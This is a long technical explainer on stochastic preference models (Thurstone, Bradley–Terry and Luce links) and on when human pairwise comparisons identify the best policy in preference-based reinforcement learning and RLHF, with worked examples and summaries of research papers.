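# Stochastic preference models with hidden rewards, and how they identify the best policy

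## What does it mean for a preference probability to depend on a hidden reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or driving carefully, have no obvious formula for the reward, and a program can often score well on a careless formula without doing what its designers wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the numerical rewards with comparisons. A judge, usually a person, looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and the program learns from many such picks. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists robot teaching, game playing and clinical trials among the uses of this method, and developers of language models now rely on it too.

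The theory usually assumes that the picks depend on a numerical reward that the learner never observes. A stochastic preference model is a rule that turns this hidden reward into the probability of each pick. The learner has to infer from the picks which behaviour earns the most hidden reward.

### Policies, returns and values

Suppose a robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk in two steps. Its *state* is where it stands, and an *action* is what it does there. From the kitchen it can take the hall, which is slow but never crowded, or the lounge, which is quicker but crowded one time in five. At the second step it either walks or hurries, and hurrying spills some of the coffee. The hidden reward for the first step is 0 for taking the hall and 1 for taking the lounge. For the second step, the reward is 2 for walking on from the hall or through an empty lounge, and −2 for walking through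 a crowded lounge. The reward for hurrying is 1 less than for walking in every case.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "take the hall, then walk" gives those two actions probability 1. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and a *segment* is part of a trajectory. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, though some authors discount later rewards. If the robot walks, the return is 0 + 2 = 2 by the hall, 1 + 2 = 3 through an empty lounge and 1 − 2 = −1 through a crowded one. The *value* of a policy is its expected return from a given state. From the kitchen, the value of the hall policy is 2 and that of the lounge policy is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. Hurrying lowers both values, so taking the lounge and walking is the best, or *optimal*, policy.

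A learner with access to the rewards could do this sum. In the preference setting it sees only which of two trajectories the judge picked. (Judges can also compare single actions or states, but Xu and colleagues describe comparisons of trajectories as the most common arrangement.)

Answering a prompt with a language model is the same problem with one step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. The policy is then the probability of giving response y to prompt x, and the return is the reward r(x, y). Many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another, which makes the task a *contextual bandit*, in which each action earns its reward at once and does not affect what comes next. The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model answers. A user asked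 who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. A learner can see from this comparison which answer the user preferred, but not how much better it was.

### From a reward difference to a probability

Call anything a judge can compare an item: a trajectory, a segment or a response. Write r(a) for the hidden reward of item a, or for its return if it has several steps. The general model is

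P(a preferred to b) = F((r(a) − r(b))/c).

F is the *link function*. It is increasing, so a larger advantage makes a win more likely. F(0) is 1/2, so two items with equal rewards are each picked half the time, and F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. The positive number c is the *noise scale*. The better item wins almost every time when c is small relative to the reward differences, but only slightly more than half the time when c is large.

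The assumption that only the gap between the two rewards matters is stronger than it may look. Two dreadful essays that differ in reward by one unit must produce the same split of picks as two excellent essays that differ by one unit, even if one pair is harder to compare. This is a premise of the mathematics, and whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

The normal link, in which F is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, came first. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced it in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to measure things with no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens. He supposed that a specimen's perceived value fluctuates around a typical level, and that the observer picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. In the simplest version, his Case V, every specimen's perceived value has the same spread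 σ. If the fluctuations are independent, the difference between two perceived values has a spread of √2 × σ, which is the noise scale. When observers pick one specimen over another 84% of the time, its typical value is higher by one noise scale, or about 1.41σ.

The logistic link, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives the *Bradley–Terry model*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players. The model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. The Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula in different units.

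The linear link, F(z) = 1/2 + z, makes the algebra easiest. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, it is valid only when no two items' rewards differ by more than c/2.

The table gives the logistic probabilities for c = 1. The last two columns show the other links, each rescaled to match the logistic link at a difference of 1.

| r(a) − r(b) | Logistic: P(a preferred) | Logistic: odds on a | Normal, rescaled | Linear, rescaled |
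|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 | 0.999 | impossible (above 1) |

The logistic and normal columns are similar until the differences get large, where the logistic link gives the worse item a noticeably better chance. At a difference of 5, the worse item wins about 7 times in 1,000 under the logistic link and 1 time in 1,000 under the normal link.

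The noise scale can matter more than the shape of the curve. Xu and colleagues simulated judges using the logistic link with the noise scale c set to 0.001 and to 1. In one test environment, a small grid, rewards came in increments of 1/3 and the best possible return was 2/3. At c = 0.001, an option that leads by 1/3 practically always wins, and only exact ties are random. At c = 1, the same lead wins 58.3% of the time. The straight line 1/2 + z/4 gives the same figure because the logistic curve is nearly linear over so short a range.

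### Two derivations of the logistic link

One argument for a logistic curve in particular keeps Thurstone's picture but changes the noise. Suppose the perceived value of item a is r(a) + c × G(a), where G(a) is a random term, independent for each item, and the judge picks the item with the larger perceived value. Suppose also that each random term has a *Gumbel distribution*, for which P(G ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). This is a lopsided bell curve used in statistics to study the largest of many random quantities. The picks then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and proves it in a few lines.

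A Gumbel variable is −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1, like the wait for a radioactive decay. Put v(a) = e^(r(a)/c). Now divide both perceived values by c and take exponentials. Item a wins when v(a)/Y(a) is greater than v(b)/Y(b), or in other words when Y(a)/v(a) is less than Y(b)/v(b). Dividing a waiting time by v(a) speeds it up to a rate of v(a), so the comparison has become a race between two alarm clocks that ring at random, one at rate v(a) and the other at rate v(b). The chance that a's clock rings first is the integral, over all times y from zero upwards, of the chance that a rings at y while b is still silent:

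∫ v(a) e^(−v(a)y) × e^(−v(b)y) dy = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)).

Dividing top and bottom by v(a) turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))/c)), the logistic link.

The noise terms need not be fully independent. A judge in a generous mood may see both items as better than usual, but a shift common to both cancels when the judge compares them. Yellott showed that other kinds of noise give the same logistic probabilities for pairs, so no number of paired comparisons could establish that a judge's noise is Gumbel. When judges also choose among three items at a time, the Gumbel distribution becomes the only candidate.

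The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise at all. He started from a condition on choices from menus of any size, now known as Luce's choice axiom. In the form that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, give it, for any item a in a smaller menu M′ that is itself part of a larger menu M,

P(a from M) = P(a from M′) × P(any member of M′ from M).

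Suppose a customer chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. When the milk runs out, the axiom requires coffee and tea to keep their old ratio, so the customer chooses coffee 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of the time. In general, let M contain every item, let M′ contain only a and b, and let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from M. If every item has a nonzero probability, the axiom rearranges to P(a preferred to b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), and setting r(a) = c log v(a) gives Bradley–Terry again.

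However, the derivation needs menus with more than two options. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, the axiom places no restriction on a judge who only sees pairs, which is usual in preference learning. The axiom is a reason to find the logistic curve plausible, but paired data cannot test it directly.

Yellott found a weaker condition that connects the two derivations. Suppose someone chooses among k identical cups of coffee, k identical cups of tea and k identical glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. Among models that add independent, identically distributed noise to each item's value, only those with Gumbel noise have this property.

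### Chains and cycles

Paired data can test a different consequence of the model. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a beating b, meaning the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss, are v(a)/v(b). These odds multiply along a chain, so v(a)/v(b) times v(b)/v(d) is v(a)/v(d). If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats d 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at each link. The model then predicts, without any direct comparison of a with d, that a beats d at odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time.

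If the chain continues from d back to a, the odds multiply to exactly 1. They cannot all be greater than 1, so the preferences cannot form a cycle in which a is the favourite against b, b against d, and d against a. Only the logistic link makes the odds multiply in this way, but every increasing link with F(0) = 1/2 rules out such cycles among items, because the favourite in each pair is the item with the higher reward.

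Individual picks can still form a cycle by chance. With the figures above, the probability that three independent picks are a over b, b over d and d over a is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 0.064. The opposite cycle has probability 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 0.064. Under Bradley–Terry, the two probabilities are equal for any three items, a property called Luce's product rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm interpret it as requiring that violations of transitivity not be systematic. If a judge's cycles ran mostly in one direction, that would be evidence against the model.

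### Error and disagreement

A split of 73 picks to 27 can come from one judge who compares the same pair 100 times and wavers, or from 100 judges who compare it once each and are all sure of their answers. The same formula describes both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because only the wavering judge would sometimes switch.

The meaning of r differs between the two cases. For the wavering judge, r(a) is her own typical assessment of a, and a pick that goes against it is an error by her own standards. For the confident judges, r(a) summarizes the group and may not match any member's view, and none of them has made an error.

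Thurstone kept these situations apart as his Case I and Case II. He argued that for a single observer the bell curve is part of how the scale is defined, but for a group it is a real assumption, which he thought safe unless the judges fall into camps that favour or dislike particular features of the specimens. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he noted that when the thing being judged has no objective measure, the proportions in his law count similar judgments, and there is no standard for calling any of them "correct". Liu and colleagues describe the feedback used to train language models as both noisy and heterogeneous across annotators, so pooled data probably contain both variation within each annotator's judgments and differences between annotators. The technical literature's talk of "noise" tends to hide the differences between annotators.

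### Order, gaps and winners

In an *error-free comparison*, the item with the higher reward always wins, so any number of these comparisons reveals only the order of the items, which is *ordinal* information. If the judge sometimes picks the worse item, the share of picks each item gets can also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which is *cardinal* information. Under Bradley–Terry, r(a) − r(b) equals c times the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks a over b, so a 73% share of the picks for a means a gap of one noise unit and an 88% share means a gap of two.

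The coffee robot shows why the sizes of the returns matter. Its three returns, in order, are 3, 2 and −1. If the judge minded collisions more, a trip through a crowded lounge might be worth −10 instead of −1. The order would stay the same, but the value of the lounge policy would fall to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.4, below the hall policy's 2, so the hall policy would become the best. With c = 1, the crowded trip loses to the hall at odds of about 20 to 1 if it is worth −1, and about 160,000 to 1 if it is worth −10. The frequencies differ, but a learner would need a great many picks to measure the second.

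A more direct way to find a winner is to compare the options with each other. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Among single items, an item with a higher reward than all the others is the Condorcet winner under any of the three links. Policies are harder to compare because a policy can produce a different trajectory on each run. Xu and colleagues therefore define the preference between two policies in terms of the chance that a random trajectory from one beats a random trajectory from the other. For the robot with its original rewards and c = 1, a lounge trajectory beats a hall trajectory with probability 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.59. In this example, the policy that wins more often also has the higher value, but the two definitions don't guarantee this in general.

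That leaves two questions. How much can we learn about the hidden reward from choice frequencies, even with unlimited choices? And is that enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward?

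## Why can error-free comparisons fail to identify the best policy?

Enough error-free comparisons would put every trajectory in its correct order, but they would not show how far apart the returns are. Where chance affects what happens, the value of a policy also depends on those gaps, so a learner can know the whole order and still pick the wrong policy.

### A cycle made of correct comparisons

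Xu and colleagues give a two-step example. The first action gives no reward, but together with chance it determines the next state. The second step gives a reward set by that state. Three policies differ in their first action.

| Policy | Possible returns | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 1 | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

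Policy 2 is the best by a clear margin. An error-free judge compares one trajectory from each of two policies. Policy 1 beats policy 0 whenever policy 0 gets 0.01, which happens 80% of the time. Policy 2 beats policy 1 whenever policy 2 gets 0.5, which happens 60% of the time. Policy 0 beats policy 2 if policy 0 gets 1 (probability 0.2), or if it gets 0.01 while policy 2 gets nothing (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32), for a total of 52%. Each policy loses to one of the others more often than not, so there is no Condorcet winner. Policy 2 has the highest value but loses most of its comparisons with policy 0, which is worth about 30% less.

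The judge always ranks the five outcomes in the same order, 1, 0.5, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so her own preferences contain no cycle. The cycle among the policies arises because a win counts the same whatever its size. Policy 1 usually beats policy 0 by 0.01 but occasionally loses by 0.98. The same effect occurs in sets of dice where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

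Win rates can favor the wrong policy even without a cycle. In a simpler example from the same paper, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value of the second but loses to it 90% of the time. If these are the only two policies, the second is the Condorcet winner despite its lower value.

Policy 2 is the unique best policy measured by hidden reward, but the win rates don't identify it. Xu and colleagues describe their cycle as having no unique optimal policy, which is right only if "optimal" means beating every other policy. They mention the *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against every single policy, but set it aside because finding one usually means handling an exponential number of policies. It would not identify the best policy here either. The mixture that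 wins half the time against each of the three policies uses policy 2 about 71% of the time, policy 0 about 24% and policy 1 about 5%. Its value is about 0.265, less than the learner would get by always using policy 2.

### Identical comparisons, opposite best actions

Instead of relying on win rates, a learner could use the comparisons to put the outcomes in order, count how often each policy reaches each outcome, and then try to calculate the policies' values. But the order doesn't determine those values, because many different rewards fit it.

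Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy, using a single choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earns 0. The risky action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, and the loss earns −10. If the win earns 11, the risky action is better because its value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. If the win earns 9, its value is −0.5, so the safe action is better. In both cases an error-free judge prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A learner could therefore fit the data perfectly with a win of 9 when the true reward is 11, and choose the safe action when the risky one is better.

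The learner fails here even by a lenient standard. Knox and colleagues only require it to find any reward function with the same set of optimal policies as the hidden rewards, and they allow it unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments.

The three-policy example has the same defect. The next table changes one reward at a time but keeps the five outcomes in the same order, so every comparison and every win rate stays the same.

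| Rewards of the five outcomes | Value of policy 0 | Value of policy 1 | Value of policy 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.208 | 0.02 | 0.3 | policy 2 |
| 1, **0.1**, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.208 | 0.02 | 0.06 | policy 0 |
| 1, 0.5, **0.45**, 0.01, 0 | 0.208 | 0.45 | 0.3 | policy 1 |

Any of the three policies could be the best one, and error-free comparisons of trajectories cannot show which.

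Ambiguity about the reward can occur without a missing winner, and vice versa. For the coffee robot, an error-free judge prefers a lounge trajectory to a hall trajectory 80% of the time, so the lounge route clearly wins. It wins whether a walk through a crowded lounge is worth −1 or −10, although the hall is the better route in the second case. Conversely, the win rates of Xu and colleagues' three policies form a cycle even if the learner can read the rewards directly and identify policy 2 as the best. The cycle is a reason not to choose policies by win rate, but the ambiguity is a worse problem because no analysis of the same comparisons can remove it without a further assumption about the reward.

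### Outcomes and lotteries

Economists encountered this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. They call any list of outcomes with their probabilities a *lottery*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. In a world with chance events, a policy amounts to a lottery over trajectories. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery, but the judge has only ranked the individual trajectories.

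In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some numerical utility. The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences are transitive. Their preferences are also continuous, which means that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. The last condition is independence, which means that mixing the same extra lottery into both options never reverses a preference. The person's ranking of lotteries then determines the utility completely, except for its zero point and unit.

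The proof shows how to measure the gaps. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

In the safe-or-risky example, the judge is indifferent when p times the value of the win equals (1 − p) times 10. If the win is worth 11, then p = 10/21, or about 0.476. If the win is worth 9, then p = 10/19, or about 0.526. Because one half lies between these two values, we could distinguish the cases with a single question, asking the judge to choose between the safe outcome and a fair coin toss between the win and the loss.

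Knox and colleagues explain their result by noting that preferences over outcomes support only an ordinal utility, which may not capture preferences over actions whose outcomes depend on chance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to sequential tasks. If a judge ranks lotteries over trajectories by expected return, her error-free answers determine the returns of all complete trajectories that can occur, up to an added constant and a positive multiple, neither of which changes the best policy.

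The problem is therefore what the judge compares, not how accurate she is. Even if she makes no errors, her choices may not reveal the reward gaps when she compares only outcomes. One remedy is to ask people to compare lotteries, which can reveal the gaps. Another is to rely on errors whose frequency depends on the reward gap. Such errors can also remove the cycle among the three policies.

### How much of the reward stays open

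The counterexamples show that an error-free order can leave too much undetermined to identify the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much it leaves undetermined in general. The theorem covers a favorable case in which the judge compares every possible pair of segments, of any length, including an empty segment with a return of 0.

In every environment, the judge's order of the segments stays the same if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, or if the rewards of impossible transitions change. The learner can therefore recover the rewards of possible transitions at most up to a common positive multiple. The theorem also shows that, apart from changes to impossible transitions, a change in the rewards can preserve the order of the segments only if it keeps single-step rewards in the same order and zero rewards at zero. This is because the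 learner can always infer the order of single-step rewards from the judge's comparisons of single steps with each other, and their signs from her comparisons of single steps with the empty segment.

Both extremes occur. The paper demonstrates the more informative one in a world with one state and two actions, where rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step. The first action earns 1 and the second earns 1 + γ, so taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. The judge's indifference between these two segments fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Error-free comparisons can therefore carry cardinal information when segments of different lengths let the judge weigh one reward against a sum of others.

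The paper's example of the less informative extreme is a world with one positive reward followed by zeros forever. Any positive number fits the data, but this does no harm because that world has only one action. In the safe-or-risky world, any positive number likewise fits for the win and any negative number for the loss, but there the choice of numbers can change which action is best.

For complete trajectories from the starting state, Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the ambiguity and leave the exact answer open. They also compare what many kinds of data reveal, including expert demonstrations. The ambiguity in most of these sources is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, and the paper calls them "insufficient in stochastic environments".

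### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model's value is an average over many prompts, so differences between prompts can have the same effect as chance in the earlier examples. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B gives slightly better answers to the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, model A has a far higher average value.

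Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always choose the most preferred of the available models. Their proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm would give both developers the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them. The paper treats the preference as a single developer's, so the difficulty doesn't come from averaging over people who disagree.

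Whether error-free comparisons identify the best policy depends largely on which models are available. If a developer could choose the response to each prompt separately, the model with the best response to every prompt would be preferred under any weighting of the prompts, and error-free comparisons would find it. In practice, the same network weights produce all the responses, and training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages moving the response probabilities away from those of the original model. Improving the response to one prompt may therefore worsen the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while they trained a model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than before. A higher loss on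 an example does not necessarily mean a worse answer, but it suggests that trade-offs happen.

Real judges make errors, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that their choice frequencies could reveal the gaps, because a difference can be easy to see without being important. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are almost equal even though the second improvement matters far more. They also point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. This objection is less decisive, because a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, but the estimated gaps then depend on how well the model generalizes.

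One remedy is to ask for the size of each preference. A labeler states how much she would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and the learner fits reward differences to these amounts by least squares. If the data include amounts for every prompt and every pair of responses, the available model with the highest average fitted reward is always the most preferred one. This assumes that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is worth the same to the labeler however much she has already spent.

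Five labelers made more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took. No money changed hands, so the amounts were hypothetical. In the most direct test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask labelers which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the version trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, against 33% for ordinary DPO.

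The gains were smaller in full-scale training. On held-out comparisons, models trained with the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with stated amounts and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each comparison by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained with amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if the amounts shift effort from minor improvements to major ones, but it doesn't show that stated amounts measure importance accurately.

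Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, agree that the strength of a preference matters but are warier of asking people to rate it, because rating takes extra effort and people may not judge their own preferences well. They infer strength from signals such as response times, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as the answers of a single annotator. In synthetic tests, it needed only 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. But the response times in those tests were simulated, so whether the results hold for real annotators depends on how closely their response times follow the strength of their preferences.

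### When the order is enough

Error-free comparisons are enough to identify the best policy when each policy leads to one certain trajectory and the judge can compare whole trajectories. The value of a policy is then the return of its trajectory, so the best policy is the one whose trajectory ranks highest. Xu and colleagues prove that the judge can even make mistakes if nothing else depends on chance, as long as she picks the better trajectory with some fixed probability above one half. We can't infer the gaps between returns from her error rate, but we only need the order of the returns to find the best policy.

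Their simulations fit this. In the small grid, where each move has only one possible result, their learning algorithm almost always found the exact optimal policy when the noise scale was 0.001. Random outcomes don't guarantee failure either. With error-free comparisons in randomly generated environments, where the outcomes of actions depended on chance, the algorithm still outperformed two earlier methods, though that doesn't mean it found the best policy.

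Error-free comparisons can also fail to identify the best policy when the judge doesn't compare whole trajectories. Knox and colleagues give a second proof of their theorem in which nothing is random but the judge sees only short segments. Suppose a traveller can leave a maze at once for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each step earns −4, for a return of −8, and worse if each step earns −6, for a return of −12. A judge who compares single steps prefers a step of the detour to the immediate exit in both cases, so her choices cannot show which route is better. Comparing the two complete routes would show this. The same problem can arise with longer segments if the detour is longer still.

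Even when returns depend on chance, their order is sometimes enough to rule out a policy. If, for every level of return, one policy is at least as likely as another to reach that level or better, then its value is at least as high, whatever the gaps between the returns. For the coffee robot, this means that walking through the lounge is better than hurrying, because walking gives 3 or −1 where hurrying gives 2 or −2, with the same probabilities. The test doesn't determine whether the lounge is better than the hall, because the lounge is more likely to give a return of 3 but the hall is more likely to give at least 2. None of Xu and colleagues' three policies passes this test against either of the others.

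## When does reward-dependent noise make the best policy identifiable?

When a judge makes fewer errors as the gap in reward grows, her comparisons can identify the best policy in cases where error-free comparisons cannot. In the earlier safe-or-risky example, the best action depended on whether the win was worth 11 or 9. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 5. She prefers the win to the safe outcome 90.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 85.8% of the time if it is worth 9. About a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to tell which value is correct.

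Errors that are equally common in every pair don't help identify the best policy. If the judge picks the worse item 10% of the time regardless of the reward gap, every winning margin in the three-policy cycle shrinks by a fifth but none reverses, so the cycle remains. Skalse and colleagues warn that logistic noise reveals the relative sizes of the reward gaps because of its exact form, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal them.

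A learner can convert the preference probabilities back into reward differences and calculate each policy's value, or it can ignore the reward and look for the policy that wins most often. These methods can select different policies, even with unlimited data from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

### Inverting the link

If P is the chance that the judge picks a over b, the Bradley–Terry model gives, as before,

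r(a) − r(b) = c × log(P/(1 − P)).

For any other strictly increasing link F, the inverse function F⁻¹(P) takes the place of the log-odds.

To compare policies, the learner chooses one outcome b as a baseline and measures every other outcome against it. It then averages over the outcomes of each policy:

v(π) − r(b) = c × the sum, over outcomes o, of (chance that π leads to o) × (log-odds of o over b).

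The baseline's reward r(b) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest sum has the highest value. The learner doesn't need to know c if it is the same in every comparison, because multiplying all the sums by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

The next table applies this to the three-policy example, with c = 1 and policy 1's outcome as the baseline.

| Return of outcome | Reached by | Chance of beating the baseline | Log-odds |
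|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | policy 0, 20% of the time | 0.727 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | policy 2, 60% | 0.618 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 (baseline) | policy 1, always | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | policy 0, 80% | 0.4975 | −0.01 |
| 0 | policy 2, 40% | 0.495 | −0.02 |

The sum for policy 0 is 0.2 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. For policy 1 it is 0, and for policy 2 it is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.28. Each sum equals the policy's true value (0.208, 0.02 and 0.3, respectively) minus the baseline's value of 0.02, so policy 2 is best.

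*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turns the same idea into a general method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learner compares trajectories with one fixed trajectory, inverts the link and passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward. The judge compares only trajectories that the learner has produced, since people may find artificial ones hard to judge.

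The method requires the learner to know the shape of the link. Wang and colleagues prove that if two different links are possible, even exact preference probabilities may not determine the best policy. The probabilities must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1. An error-free judge fails this condition for every pair of unequal items, because it prefers the better item with probability 1.

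The learner must also estimate each probability accurately, which gets harder as the reward difference grows. Suppose the link has a slope of at least α over the whole range of possible reward differences. After m comparisons of one pair, a standard inequality guarantees that the observed share of picks is within √(ln(2/δ)/m) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues show that the error in the estimated reward difference is then at most 2/α times that amount. The logistic curve flattens quickly, so α is tiny if large differences are possible. With c = 1 and differences of up to H, α is about e^(−H), and the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy grows like e^(2H). Wang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis, using the slope near each actual difference, would reduce this number.

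In the coffee robot example with c = 1, measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1/(0.01 × P(1 − P)) comparisons. If a walk through a crowded lounge has a return of −1, it is 3 units worse than the hall, and the learner needs about 2,200 comparisons. If the return is −10, the gap is 12 units and the learner needs about 16 million. But the learner may not need such a precise measurement to choose a route. An empty lounge is 1 unit better than the hall and occurs 80% of the time, so the lounge route is better only if the crowded trip is less than 4 units worse than the hall. At 4 units, the judge would still pick the crowded trip about once in 55 comparisons. If she picks the hall over the crowded trip 300 times in a row, the learner can be fairly confident that the hall route is better without knowing how bad the crowded trip is.

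Finally, the learner has to know how likely each outcome is under each policy, and preferences don't contain this information. The judge can tell the robot how much she dislikes a collision, but the robot has to visit the lounge to find out how often it is crowded.

In practice, the learner can sample outcomes instead of listing them. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the difference in value between two policies as follows:

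1. Run both policies many times and pair each trajectory from one with a trajectory from the other.
2. Have several people compare each pair, and calculate the share who prefer the first policy's trajectory.
3. Convert each share into a reward difference by inverting the link.
4. Average the differences.

Each outcome appears in the sample about as often as the policy produces it, so the average approaches the difference in value. If everyone agrees about a pair, the share is 0 or 1 and the inverse is infinite. The method therefore replaces extreme shares with the share that the largest possible difference in return would produce.

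Having several people compare the same pair matters because with only one comparison per pair, every share is 0 or 1. After the adjustment, each win counts as the largest possible difference and each loss as its negative. The average then depends only on how many comparisons each policy won, so the learner is comparing win rates regardless of which link it inverts.

### When win rates follow values

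Xu and colleagues base their algorithms on win rates. Let φ_s(π₁, π₂) be the winning margin of policy π₁ over policy π₂ from state s. This is the chance that a random trajectory from π₁ beats a random trajectory from π₂, minus 1/2. Their Assumption 1 is that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever π₁ has a higher value than π₂ from any state s,

φ_s(π₁, π₂) ≥ C₀ × (v_π₁(s) − v_π₂(s)).

If one policy has a higher value than all the others, the right-hand side is positive whenever that policy is compared with another, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the search is inexact and the learner returns a policy that loses to the best one by a margin of at most ε, its value is at most ε/C₀ below the best policy's.

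The assumption is about policies, but the judge compares trajectories. Proposition 2 of the same paper gives two conditions on her comparisons, either of which guarantees the assumption.

The first is a linear link. The judge then prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ with probability 1/2 + (r(τ) − r(τ′))/c. A policy's winning margin is the average of (r(τ) − r(τ′))/c over random trajectories from the two policies. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

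φ_s(π₁, π₂) = (v_π₁(s) − v_π₂(s))/c.

Assumption 1 therefore holds with C₀ = 1/c, however much the outcomes depend on chance. In the three-policy example, the returns differ by up to 1, so c must be at least 2 to keep every probability between 0 and 1. At c = 2, policy 2 wins 54.6% of comparisons with policy 0 and 64% of comparisons with policy 1.

The second condition is the case described earlier, in which actions have certain results and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability 1/2 + k, where k > 0. Each policy produces a single trajectory, so the policy with the higher value wins with a probability that exceeds one half by k. Xu and colleagues scale the rewards so that values lie between 0 and 1. Two values therefore differ by at most 1, and Assumption 1 holds with C₀ = k. The judge makes no errors when k = 1/2.

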